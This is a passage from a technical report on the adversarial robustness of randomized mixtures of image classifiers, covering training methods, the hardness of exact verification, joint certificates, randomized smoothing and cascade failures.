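The way BARRE builds its training images probably explains much of this. The first member trains on perturbations aimed only at itself. The second trains on perturbations aimed at an even mixture of itself and the first, so it has half the weight in the attack. The fifth member has only about a fifth of the weight. Later members therefore see fewer perturbations that exploit their own weaknesses. In boosted adversarial training, the extreme case, the second network has no weight in the attack it trains against, and its robust accuracy is zero.

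This weakening can cancel nearly all of the benefit of greater diversity. On CIFAR-100, the four ResNet-18 networks in the BARRE mixture have an average robust accuracy of 21.4%, and the mixture scores 26.93%. Four independently trained networks average 24.3%, and their mixture scores 26.73%. BARRE's mixture gains more than twice as much over its members' average, but because that average is lower, it finishes only 0.2 points ahead.

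The effect is stronger for MRBoost. On CIFAR-100 with MobileNetV1, robust accuracy falls from 23.5% for the first network to 11.3% for the fifth, and clean accuracy falls from 51.9% to 38.9%. The five-member mixture has a robust accuracy of 24.76% with equal weights. Searching for better weights raises this to 25.95%, but a mixture of independently trained networks reaches 25.74% without any attempt to make the members differ.

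### Training against a stronger attack

Training against a stronger attack does not solve the problem either. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BARRE's second member against ARC, the mixture became more robust on the training images but less robust on the test images. Training may have separated the members' vulnerabilities only on the training images.

This mixture's higher clean accuracy suggests another possible explanation, which the experiment does not test. ARC targets the members one at a time, so its final perturbation may fool only the first member. In that case, the second member trains on an image it already classifies correctly, which does little to fix its weaknesses. The expected-loss attack pushes the image towards both members' boundaries at once, so it may be more useful for training even though it is less reliable for testing.

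Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also conclude that training with stronger attacks does not produce more robust mixtures. Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiment covers only one pair of small mixtures, so it does not rule out a better way of using ARC or LCA in training. Such a method would have to increase the share of separately vulnerable points among new images without making the members much weaker.

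## Why is the exact robustness of a mixture hard to compute?

Every measured robust accuracy in the last two sections came from an attack, so the true values could be lower. To compute a mixture's exact adversarial risk, an evaluator needs to find the worst allowed perturbation for each image and prove that no other is worse, which is usually harder than finding it.

### What a failed attack proves

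If a perturbation within the budget fools members with a total weight of 0.60, the worst-case error on that image is at least 0.60, which anyone can confirm by running the members on the altered image. A failed attack does not put an upper limit on the error, because a different attack might succeed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them with attacks adapted to the defence.

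Proving an upper bound on the error requires an argument that covers every allowed perturbation at once, because there are too many to check one by one. At the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, each of the 3,072 colour values in an image can take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10^3,780 altered images.

In the earlier example with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, perturbation B fools members 2 and 3, so the worst-case error is at least 0.60. To prove that it is exactly 0.60, an evaluator has to show that no perturbation fools either of the heavier pairs, members 1 and 2 or members 1 and 3. This also rules out a perturbation that fools all three members, because it would fool both pairs.

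Complexity theory describes the same asymmetry with the classes NP and co-NP, which *Complexity of Error Bounds for Systems of Linear Inequalities* (2025) defines in the standard way. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in co-NP if every "no" has such a proof. Whether an attacker can raise the error to 0.60 is in NP, because a perturbation that does so is the proof. Whether the error stays below 0.60 under every allowed perturbation is in co-NP, because the same perturbation would prove that the answer is "no".

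A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. The classic NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which is deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Unless P = NP, no NP-hard problem has a method that solves every case in polynomial time.

A mixture can be hard to verify because each network is itself complicated, or because there are many possible sets of networks that an attack might fool together.

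### One network is already hard

A single linear classifier presents neither difficulty. Suppose its score w · x + b is positive at an input it labels correctly. In the maximum norm, the attacker does best by changing every number by the full ε, in whichever direction lowers the score. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the distance to the boundary is

distance = (w · x + b) / (|w_1| + … + |w_d|)

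For the Euclidean norm, we divide by the length of w instead. With weights of 3 and −4 and a score of 2, the distance is 2/7 (about 0.29) in the maximum norm and 2/5 in the Euclidean norm. If the distance is greater than ε, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. If it is smaller, the same calculation gives one that does.

A neural network has no such formula because its units switch on and off. The usual unit, called a ReLU, computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(z, 0). It is on when z is positive and off otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network becomes linear, and the inputs that produce this pattern of on and off units are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If perturbations are measured in the maximum norm, linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether the network misclassifies any of these inputs. But a network with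 N units has up to 2^N patterns.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network for handwritten digits with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. These 96 units have up to 2^96 on/off patterns, or about 8 · 10^28. Many of the patterns never occur near a given image, because some units stay on or stay off for every change within the attacker's budget. Even so, exact verification is NP-hard, for which Li and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Katz and others. Deciding whether an attacker can fool the network is also in NP, because linear programming can check a suitable on/off pattern as proof, so the problem is NP-complete.

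A short construction shows how switching units can encode a logical puzzle. Take a satisfiability problem with n variables and build a network with one input x_i for each. The unaltered input has every x_i equal to 1/2, and the budget is 1/2 in the maximum norm, so the attacker can set each x_i anywhere from 0 to 1. The network computes a score from two kinds of terms:

- For each variable, it adds max(2x_i − 1, 0) + max(1 − 2x_i, 0). This sum is 1 if x_i is 0 or 1, and less than 1 in between.
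- For each condition, such as "x_1 or x_2 or not x_3", it subtracts max(1 − x_1 − x_2 − (1 − x_3), 0). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term is 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it fails.

The score reaches n only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every condition holds. Suppose the network outputs the wrong label when its score is at least n. An attacker can then fool it exactly when the satisfiability problem has a solution. The network needs only one hidden layer, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

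Li and colleagues prove a bound on the number of rounds their method needs. The bound is polynomial in the size of the network if the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, but its exponent grows with both numbers and is 3,137 for a three-layer network and images of 784 pixels.

### Many linear members

A mixture of many linear members can be hard to verify, even though linear members have no units that switch. In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that there is a budget at which it is NP-hard to decide whether the mixture's error at a data point can reach a given level. Their theorem covers equally weighted linear members, two classes, and any ℓp norm with p above 1, including the Euclidean norm.

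The proof starts from a problem about linear inequalities: if they cannot all hold at once, how many of them can? Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Amaldi and Kann for the fact that this maximum feasible subsystem problem is NP-hard. The connection with mixtures is simple, as Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023), in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, explain: fooling a linear classifier means satisfying a linear inequality. The reduction turns any such system into a mixture:

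1. Take m inequalities of the form θ_i · δ + b_i ≥ 0, and ask whether some δ satisfies at least a share α of them.
2. For each inequality, create a member that outputs 1 where the inequality holds and 0 elsewhere.
3. Put the data point at the origin and let its true label be 0. Member i is then wrong at δ exactly when δ satisfies inequality i.
4. Give every member a weight of 1/m. The mixture's error at δ is now the share of the inequalities that δ satisfies.
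5. Choose a budget so large that the attacker can reach every region into which the members' boundaries divide the space.

The error can reach α if and only if some δ satisfies a fraction α of the inequalities. A fast method for finding the worst-case error of any linear mixture would therefore solve the inequality problem quickly too.

For example, take these three inequalities in the plane:

u ≥ 1,  v ≥ 1,  u + v ≤ −1

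Any two of them can hold together, but not all three. In the Euclidean norm, a budget of √5 (about 2.24) is enough to reach every region, and the worst-case error of the corresponding mixture is 2/3. The perturbation (1, 1) achieves this error by fooling the first two members.

The problem is just as hard with a budget of 1 or 8/255 as it is with the large budget in step 5. Dividing every b_i by the same number moves all the boundaries closer to the origin and shrinks the required budget in proportion.

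### Two earlier hardness results

Meunier and colleagues had given a shorter argument in 2021 for linear members whose boundaries all pass through the data point. The size of the perturbation then doesn't matter, only its direction. We can also swap the roles of the perturbation and the members, treating the perturbation as the weight vector of a linear classifier and the members as labelled examples. Fooling as many members as possible becomes the same problem as finding a linear classifier that labels as many examples as possible correctly, which is NP-hard. (Their formula counts a score of exactly zero as an error, so leaving the input unchanged would already fool every member. The argument needs a strict inequality.)

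The hardness result in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* is weaker because it concerns reaching an exact error rather than the highest one. In its proof, each member of the mixture depends on a different coordinate of the input, and the data point is at the origin. For every set of members, some small perturbation fools exactly that set. Deciding whether the error can equal a number B therefore means deciding whether some of the members' weights add up to B, which is the NP-complete subset sum problem. But the highest error in this construction is easy to find, since a small positive step along every coordinate fools all the members at once.

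### Approximate answers

An evaluator might settle for an approximate answer. *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs* (Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter, 2002) reports that a polynomial-time method can always satisfy at least half as many inequalities as the best solution does, but that no family of such methods can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP.

Getting within a factor of two is easy if the attacker can move any distance. The attacker picks a direction that isn't parallel to any boundary. Each inequality holds far enough out in that direction or in the opposite one, so one of the two directions satisfies at least half of them. A realistic attacker has a small budget and may not be able to move far enough in either direction, so this argument doesn't guarantee half the worst-case error.

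A stronger result about learning suggests that an efficient attack can guarantee little. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51% of a set of examples, even if a simple rule, and therefore also some linear classifier, is right on 99% of them. If we swap the roles of examples and members again, this means that even when one perturbation fools 99% of a large set of linear members, it can be NP-hard to find one that fools 51%.

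If one perturbation fools all the members, however, linear programming can find such a perturbation in polynomial time by looking for a point that satisfies every inequality. The problem becomes hard when the attacker has to leave some members out and doesn't know which.

A good approximation of the error can be a bad approximation of the accuracy. Suppose the worst perturbation leaves a mixture with 1% accuracy, but an attack finds one that leaves 49%. The attack's error of 51% is more than half of the true 99%, but its estimate of the accuracy is 49 times the true value. Amaldi and colleagues note that the corresponding problem for inequalities, deleting as few as possible so that the rest can all be satisfied at once, is much harder to approximate than satisfying as many as possible.

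### Few linear members are easy

The theorem for linear mixtures is about what happens as the number of members grows, so it does not imply that a given small mixture is hard to verify. Five linear members have only 2^5 − 1 = 31 non-empty subsets. With two classes, the evaluator can check each subset for an allowed perturbation that fools all of its members, much as in Perdomo and Singer's exact method. Each check is a convex problem, and it is a linear program if the perturbation is bounded in the maximum norm.

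*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* uses the same kind of counting to prove that, for any fixed number of linear members, an attacker can find the worst perturbation in polynomial time. The evaluator can also save work by checking the subsets from heaviest to lightest and stopping at the first one that an allowed perturbation fools. If the three members with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 were linear, this would take four checks instead of seven. No allowed perturbation would fool the subsets with weights 1, 0.75 and 0.65, so the fourth check, on members 2 and 3, would give the answer of 0.60.

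Each check also produces a short proof, whichever way it turns out. If a suitable perturbation exists, the solver returns it. If not, a classical result called Farkas' lemma guarantees that we can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. For the three inequalities in the plane, we can simply add

(u − 1) + (v − 1) + (−u − v − 1) ≥ 0

The left-hand side equals −3, so no perturbation of any size fools all three members, which a failed attack could not prove.

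The number of subsets doubles with each new member. Eight members have 255 non-empty subsets, 20 have about a million, and 40 have about a trillion. An evaluator doesn't have to examine every subset separately, because if no perturbation fools all the members of a subset, none can fool all the members of a larger subset containing it. But Amaldi and colleagues note that the number of minimal conflicting sets of inequalities can also grow exponentially.

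With few inputs, most subsets never occur. For example, 40 lines divide the plane into at most 821 regions, so an attacker has at most 821 sets of members to choose from. With d inputs, the number of regions grows roughly like m^d. *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (2009) proves that the problem about inequalities is "W[1]-hard" in the number of inputs, which is evidence that the exponent in the running time has to grow with that number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, far more than the number of members in any mixture in this report, so the dimension alone doesn't rule out any subset.

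### Small mixtures of networks

The trained mixtures in the previous sections have between two and eight members. At most 255 subsets per image is a manageable number, and many need no separate check. What makes these mixtures hard to verify exactly is the cost of a single check when the members are neural networks. (*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* also contains a hardness result for an attacker who randomizes.)

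To check a pair of networks, an evaluator has to decide whether a single altered image can make both of them wrong. Showing that each network can be fooled is not enough, because fooling each one may take a different altered image. The evaluator therefore has to analyse the two networks together, with one shared input.

Analyzing the members of a mixture jointly multiplies their numbers of on/off patterns. The inputs that fool a given subset of members form one convex region if the members are linear, but can form a separate convex piece for each combined pattern if they are ReLU networks. Five networks with the small digit network's architecture but different weights have 480 hidden units in total, and so up to 2^480 combined patterns, or about 3 · 10^144. Many of these cannot occur on a shared input, but an exact method has to prove that before discarding them.

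The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments are far larger. A standard ResNet-20 has about 188,000 ReLU units per image. To decide whether one perturbation fools all five members of a ResNet-20 mixture, an exact method would have to account for about 940,000 units. Computing the mixture's exact risk would require answers for every test image.

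## What can be proved about a mixture today?

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed perturbation makes a network misclassify an input. Verifiers exist for single networks, and a defender can combine their results into a certificate for a mixture without new theory.

### Certifying the members one at a time

Suppose a verifier certifies some members at a data point, meaning it proves that they correctly label every allowed perturbation of that point. An attacker can then fool only the other members, so the mixture labels any allowed perturbation correctly with a probability of at least the total weight of the certified members.

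Let A_i be the certified accuracy of member i, which is the share of the data on which the verifier certifies it. Averaging over the data gives

robust accuracy of the mixture ≥ q_1 · A_1 + … + q_m · A_m

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the A_i, so it never exceeds the largest A_i. A defender relying only on this certificate would do best to deploy the member with the highest certified accuracy instead of randomizing.

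In the earlier example with four images and weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a perfect verifier certifies no members at the first and third images, members 1 and 2 at the second, and all three at the fourth. The certificates are therefore 0, 0.75, 0 and 1, which average 43.75%. The mixture's true robust accuracy is 53.75%, higher than the best member's 50%. The average certificate doesn't show this advantage because the certificate is 0 at the first image, where an attacker can fool any one member but never all three at once.

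### A joint proof for two members

At a separately vulnerable point, an attacker can fool each member, so no verifier can certify either one. An even mixture is still right half the time there, but proving this requires joint verification, which here means proving that no single allowed perturbation fools both members.

| What the verifier can prove at the data point | Certified accuracy of the even mixture |
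|---|---|
| Both members are safe | 1 |
| One member is safe | 1/2 |
| Only that no perturbation fools both | 1/2 |
| None of these | 0 |

If J is the share of the data in the third row, the certified accuracy of the even mixture is

(A_1 + A_2 + J) / 2

The mixture's certified accuracy is higher than the better member's when J exceeds the gap between A_1 and A_2. For example, if the members' certified accuracies are 40% and 38% and J is 6%, the mixture's certified accuracy is 42%.

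A higher certified accuracy does not prove that the mixture is more robust than its members, because their true robust accuracies may be well above their certified ones. An attack gives an upper bound on those true accuracies. If PGD fools each member on at least 59% of the data, neither has a robust accuracy above 41%, so the mixture's certified 42% proves that it is more robust than either. Without joint proofs, J is zero and this comparison can never show that the mixture is more robust.

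Judging by attacks on the CIFAR-10 mixtures trained so far, about 6% of images are separately vulnerable, so joint proofs could add only about three percentage points to the members' average.

The example with two linear members at 120 degrees has a very short joint proof. Both scores start at 0.8, a positive score is correct, and the attacker can move the input by at most 1. Adding the scores gives

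1.6 + (w_1 + w_2) · δ

At 120 degrees, the vector w_1 + w_2 has length 1, so the attacker can lower the total score by at most 1, to 0.6. If the total is positive, at least one score is positive, so no allowed perturbation makes both members wrong, and the mixture's error is at most 1/2. Bounding each score separately can't prove this, because each score can fall to −0.2 and separate bounds ignore that both scores depend on the same δ.

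If no perturbation fools both members, a proof of this kind is guaranteed to exist for linear members with two classes (see the previous section), but not for neural networks.

### Adding up the scores of networks

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) applies the same idea to networks. The method averages the members' scores, treats the result as one large network, and runs an ordinary verifier on it. If the correct class keeps the highest average under every allowed perturbation, no perturbation makes all the members give the same wrong answer.

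This is the right guarantee for what they call a unanimity ensemble, which runs every member and rejects the input if they disagree. It is too weak for a mixture with more than two classes, because the members may be wrong in different ways. Suppose class 1 is correct and an altered image produces these scores:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Member 2 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
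| Total | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The averaged ensemble classifies this image correctly by a wide margin, but both of its members misclassify it, so a mixture of the two would always get it wrong.

Jonas and Evans tested their method on handwritten digits, with perturbations of up to 0.1 in the maximum norm. Each network had two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They trained the members of an ensemble to protect different digits. In one pair, for example, the first network was trained to resist attacks on images of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the second to resist attacks on the other five digits. These are the shares of test images that they certified, using the best choice of digits for each size:

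| Networks | Unanimity | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1, trained to protect all digits | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| 2 | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 85.6% |

The unanimity figures apparently come from a simpler check, which counts an image as certified if the verifier certifies at least one member on that image. If so, the joint proofs added only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Most of the improvement over a single network came from having a specialist for each digit.

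A mixture of the same specialists would do badly, because a unanimity ensemble needs only one safe member at each image, while a mixture usually draws one of the others. The network that protects 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 has a certified accuracy of 38.1% over all digits. The two networks in the pair cover 77.3% between them, so the other network's accuracy must be similar. The member-by-member certificate for an even mixture is therefore about 39%, far below the single network's 72.7%. With ten specialists it is about 8.5%.

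Jonas and Evans also tried an exact verifier on two very small networks without convolutional layers. It reached an answer on more than 90 of 100 test images within four minutes each, but it became much slower on deeper or convolutional networks. For the results in the table, they used a faster method that relaxes the problem. Its certificates are valid, but it can fail to certify safe images.

### Giving two networks to an ordinary verifier

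A small change to the combined network makes the proof valid for mixtures with any number of classes. Let a be member 1's margin, its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, and let b be the same for member 2. A member is right when its margin is positive. Both networks receive the same altered image, and a final unit computes

max(a, b) = a + max(b − a, 0)

If this output is positive for every allowed perturbation, at least one member is right under each of them. The formula uses only sums and a ReLU, and we can compute the highest of several scores in the same way, so the whole construction is an ordinary ReLU network with one output. For a larger set of members, the output is the largest of their margins.

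The certified error at an image is the weight of the heaviest set of members that the verifier has not ruled out.

Many current verifiers use a strategy called branch and bound, which Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe as dividing the problem into simpler ones until a cheap method can settle each. For a ReLU network it works roughly like this:

1. Find the units that stay on, or stay off, for every allowed perturbation. These are linear.
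2. Replace each remaining unit with straight-line bounds, and compute a lower bound on the output.
3. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, choose an undecided unit, treat "on" and "off" as two separate problems, and repeat.

The final unit in our combined network shows how the bounds work. For any λ between 0 and 1, max(b − a, 0) is at least λ · (b − a), so the output is at least

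(1 − λ) · a + λ · b

This is a weighted sum of the two margins, as in the proof for two linear members. The verifier can choose the λ that gives the best bound, and if no λ gives a strong enough bound, it can split the problem further.

Size is the main obstacle to certifying a mixture. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 4,800 ReLU units. Two copies of that network would have about 9,600 units, while two ResNet-20 networks have about 377,000. The unit count is only a rough guide to difficulty, because units that cannot switch on or off within the perturbation budget add little work for a verifier.

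The way an evaluator joins the networks also matters. Jonas and Evans first converted convolutional layers into fully connected ones so that they could use an existing verifier unchanged. For ResNet-20, this conversion would turn the first layer's 432 weights into about 50 million. Placing the two networks' filters side by side avoids this increase, if the verifier supports it. Nobody appears to have published a joint proof for a mixture of CIFAR-10 networks.

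### Is any mixture of these networks robust?

The proofs so far concern a mixture with known weights. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020), by Dennis Gross and three colleagues, instead considers a set of classifiers without weights and an attacker who randomizes. The attacker prepares several attacks, each assigning a perturbation to every image in a data set, and chooses the probability of using each one. The defender knows these probabilities but not which attack the attacker draws, and picks the single classifier with the lowest expected error. The set is robust at level α if that error is below α for every randomized attack.

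This question turns out to be about the best mixture. Only finitely many attacks differ in which classifiers they fool on which images, so the classical minimax theorem applies exactly:

max over randomized attacks of (lowest expected error of any member) = min over q of R(q)

A set is therefore robust at level α exactly when some choice of weights has an adversarial risk below α. In the example with four images, the best weights are (1/2, 1/2, 0), with a risk of 0.375. The matching attack picks perturbation A or B with equal probability on the first image, fools member 3 on the second, and fools all three members on the third. Members 1 and 2 then each have an expected error of 0.375, and member 3 has 0.625, so no choice of weights can bring the risk below 0.375.

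The problem is NP-hard. The proof starts from a known hard yes-or-no question about one network and uses it to construct a set of classifiers. A single perturbation can fool all of these classifiers only if the answer to the question is "yes".

Gross and colleagues make the search finite by bounding the number of attacks that an optimal attacker needs. Two attacks are interchangeable if they make each classifier misclassify the same number of images. With |X| images and m classifiers, there are at most (|X| + 1)^m combinations of these counts, or 125 for four images and three classifiers. A standard result about such games lowers the bound to m attacks, or three in this example.

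The problem then becomes a list of constraints whose unknowns are the perturbations and their probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on. Each perturbation must stay within the budget, the probabilities must add up to 1, and every classifier must have an expected error of at least α. Any solution is an attack, and if a solver proves that none exists, the classifiers are robust at that level.

They gave these constraints to two kinds of solver. One was an SMT solver, which combines logic with arithmetic. The other handles mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), in which the constraints are linear but some unknowns must be whole numbers. The expected error contains products such as p · b, where b is 1 if the attack fools the classifier and 0 if not. The MILP version replaces each product with a new unknown c between 0 and 1 and three linear constraints:

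c ≥ p − 2(1 − b),  c ≤ p + 2(1 − b),  c ≤ 2b

If b is 1, the first two constraints force c to equal p, and if b is 0, the third forces c to be 0. A similar trick represents each ReLU.

The experiments were tiny, with two or three networks of up to about six layers, two classes, and two to four images at a time, each between 6 by 6 and 10 by 10 pixels. With a limit of two hours, the MILP solver finished 27 of 29 problems, most of them in under two minutes. The SMT solver finished four and never proved that a set was robust.

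The MILP solver returned "robust" in eight cases, but these results prove little. In six of them α was 1, so the solver showed only that no attack fools every network on every image. With three networks and four images, that guarantees an even mixture a robust accuracy of at least 1/12. The budgets in these cases were also very small, allowing a total change of at most 0.3 across all pixels, while every problem in which the solver found an attack allowed at least 50.

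One of the two results at α = 0.9 is also incomplete, because the solver considered only two attacks against three networks. Suppose an attacker can fool all three networks on three of the images, but any two of them at most on the fourth. Choosing evenly among the three pairs gives every network an expected error of 11/12, or about 0.917. With only two attacks, the attacker can reach no more than 0.875, so a solver limited to two would wrongly report that the set is robust at 0.9. (At α = 1 one attack is always enough, so the limit does no harm there.)

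The problem is simpler if the weights q_1, …, q_m are fixed, because the attacker no longer needs to randomize and each image can be handled separately. For each image, the solver can maximize q_1 · b_1 + … + q_m · b_m over all allowed perturbations, where b_i is 1 only if member i is wrong. This gives the exact worst-case error, and even an unfinished run gives a valid upper bound on it.

### Why guarantees from noise don't carry over

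Adding random noise to the input gives a guarantee that requires no analysis of the network at all. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, measure how much a perturbation can change a random classifier's output by the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If no allowed perturbation of any input changes the output distribution by more than κ, then

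adversarial risk ≤ ordinary risk + κ

The proof is short, because "the classifier is wrong" is one such event and its probability can therefore rise by at most κ.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a budget of ε in the Euclidean norm, they prove that

κ = 2 · Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

is enough, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If ε and σ are both 0.5, κ is about 0.38. The formula doesn't mention the network. Two images that differ slightly become hard to tell apart once both are noisy, and no later computation can make them easier to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report an accuracy above 82% on clean images, with a guarantee of 45% against perturbations of size 0.5.

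A finite mixture randomizes the network rather than the input. Its output probabilities stay constant until the input crosses some member's decision boundary, then jump by that member's full weight. With two equally weighted members, even a minute perturbation can therefore change the output distribution by 1/2. If a perturbation changes both members' answers, the distance can reach 1, and the inequality then guarantees nothing. More members make each jump smaller, but an attacker may be able to cross many boundaries within the budget. Determining how many again requires joint verification.

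The guarantee would hold for a mixture if the defender added noise to its input, but the resulting bound is never better than the best member's. Without an attack, the noisy mixture's risk is the weighted average of its noisy members' risks, and κ is the same for all of them, so the mixture's bound is the weighted average of the members' bounds.

Randomized smoothing also gets its guarantee from noise. If the class that wins its vote has probability p under the noise, no perturbation smaller than

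σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the Euclidean norm can change the answer. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this certified radius is 0.64. The probabilities of a mixture have no such meaning. All its members may agree on an image, so that p = 1, while every one of their boundaries lies just next to it.

### What is certified for averages, and what went wrong with cascades

Smoothing works well with averaged ensembles. In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) average the members' scores and then smooth the result. At a Euclidean radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, a single network had a certified accuracy of 21.9%, and a plain average of three had 24.2%. Their training method, which rewards members for having different gradients and confident predictions, raised this to 30.3%.

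The example at 120 degrees shows why an averaged ensemble benefits when its networks have different gradients. The gradients partly cancel, so the total score stays positive under every allowed perturbation. The averaged ensemble is therefore always right, while the mixture is right only half the time under attack.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) explains the benefit in terms of variance. Averaging makes the scores fluctuate less under noise, so the leading class wins more often and its certified radius grows. These are results for ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, for three ways of training the members:

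| Training method | Average certified radius, 1 network | 10 networks | Certified accuracy at radius 1, 1 network | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.535 | 0.648 | 22.0% | 29.8% |
| Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 37.2% | 38.8% |

These certificates are statistical, with a 0.1% chance of error per image. The standard procedure classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so ten networks require a million evaluations. Certification was up to 67 times faster when the procedure stopped early once the result was clear and skipped some networks when the first few agreed.

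All these ensembles are deterministic apart from sampling error, so their certificates do not apply to a mixture of the same networks.

A cascade is another deterministic way to combine certified networks. It tries them in a fixed order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. Researchers had also treated that certificate as valid for the whole cascade, but Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that it is not, even if every network's own certificate is correct. Suppose the verifier cannot certify network 1 at the original image but certifies network 2 as answering "cat". At a slightly altered image, it may certify network 1 as answering "dog". The cascade then returns "dog", although it had certified "cat" for every image near the original.

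Their attack looks for such images, and it succeeded on up to 88% of the images that a cascade had supposedly certified and classified correctly. In one case, a cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 97% had an accuracy of 11% under attack. Cascades were almost always less robust than the certified accuracy of their best single network. Mangal and colleagues instead propose a weighted vote, for which they give a valid certificate.

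A mixture could fail in the same way if its defender drew only from the members that a verifier certifies at the submitted input. The member-by-member certificate is valid because the probability of drawing each member does not depend on the input. With this rule, the probability would depend on the input, and an attacker could choose an input that makes the mixture more likely to draw a member that is confidently wrong.

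### Proofs and the program that actually runs

Most proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds them. Szász and colleagues point out that rounding makes the order of operations matter. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because the computer rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53. Subtracting first gives 1. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together.

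They hid units based on such sums in a digit classifier to make its behaviour depend on the computing environment. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed at least two of the hidden changes.

These networks were built to deceive, so the result matters most to a defender who obtains members from someone else. In a network trained without that intent, rounding errors are usually tiny and can invalidate only proofs with a very small margin. For a mixture, a joint proof is safer if it shows that at least one member's margin always stays clearly above zero, and if every member runs with the precision and order of operations that the verifier assumed.
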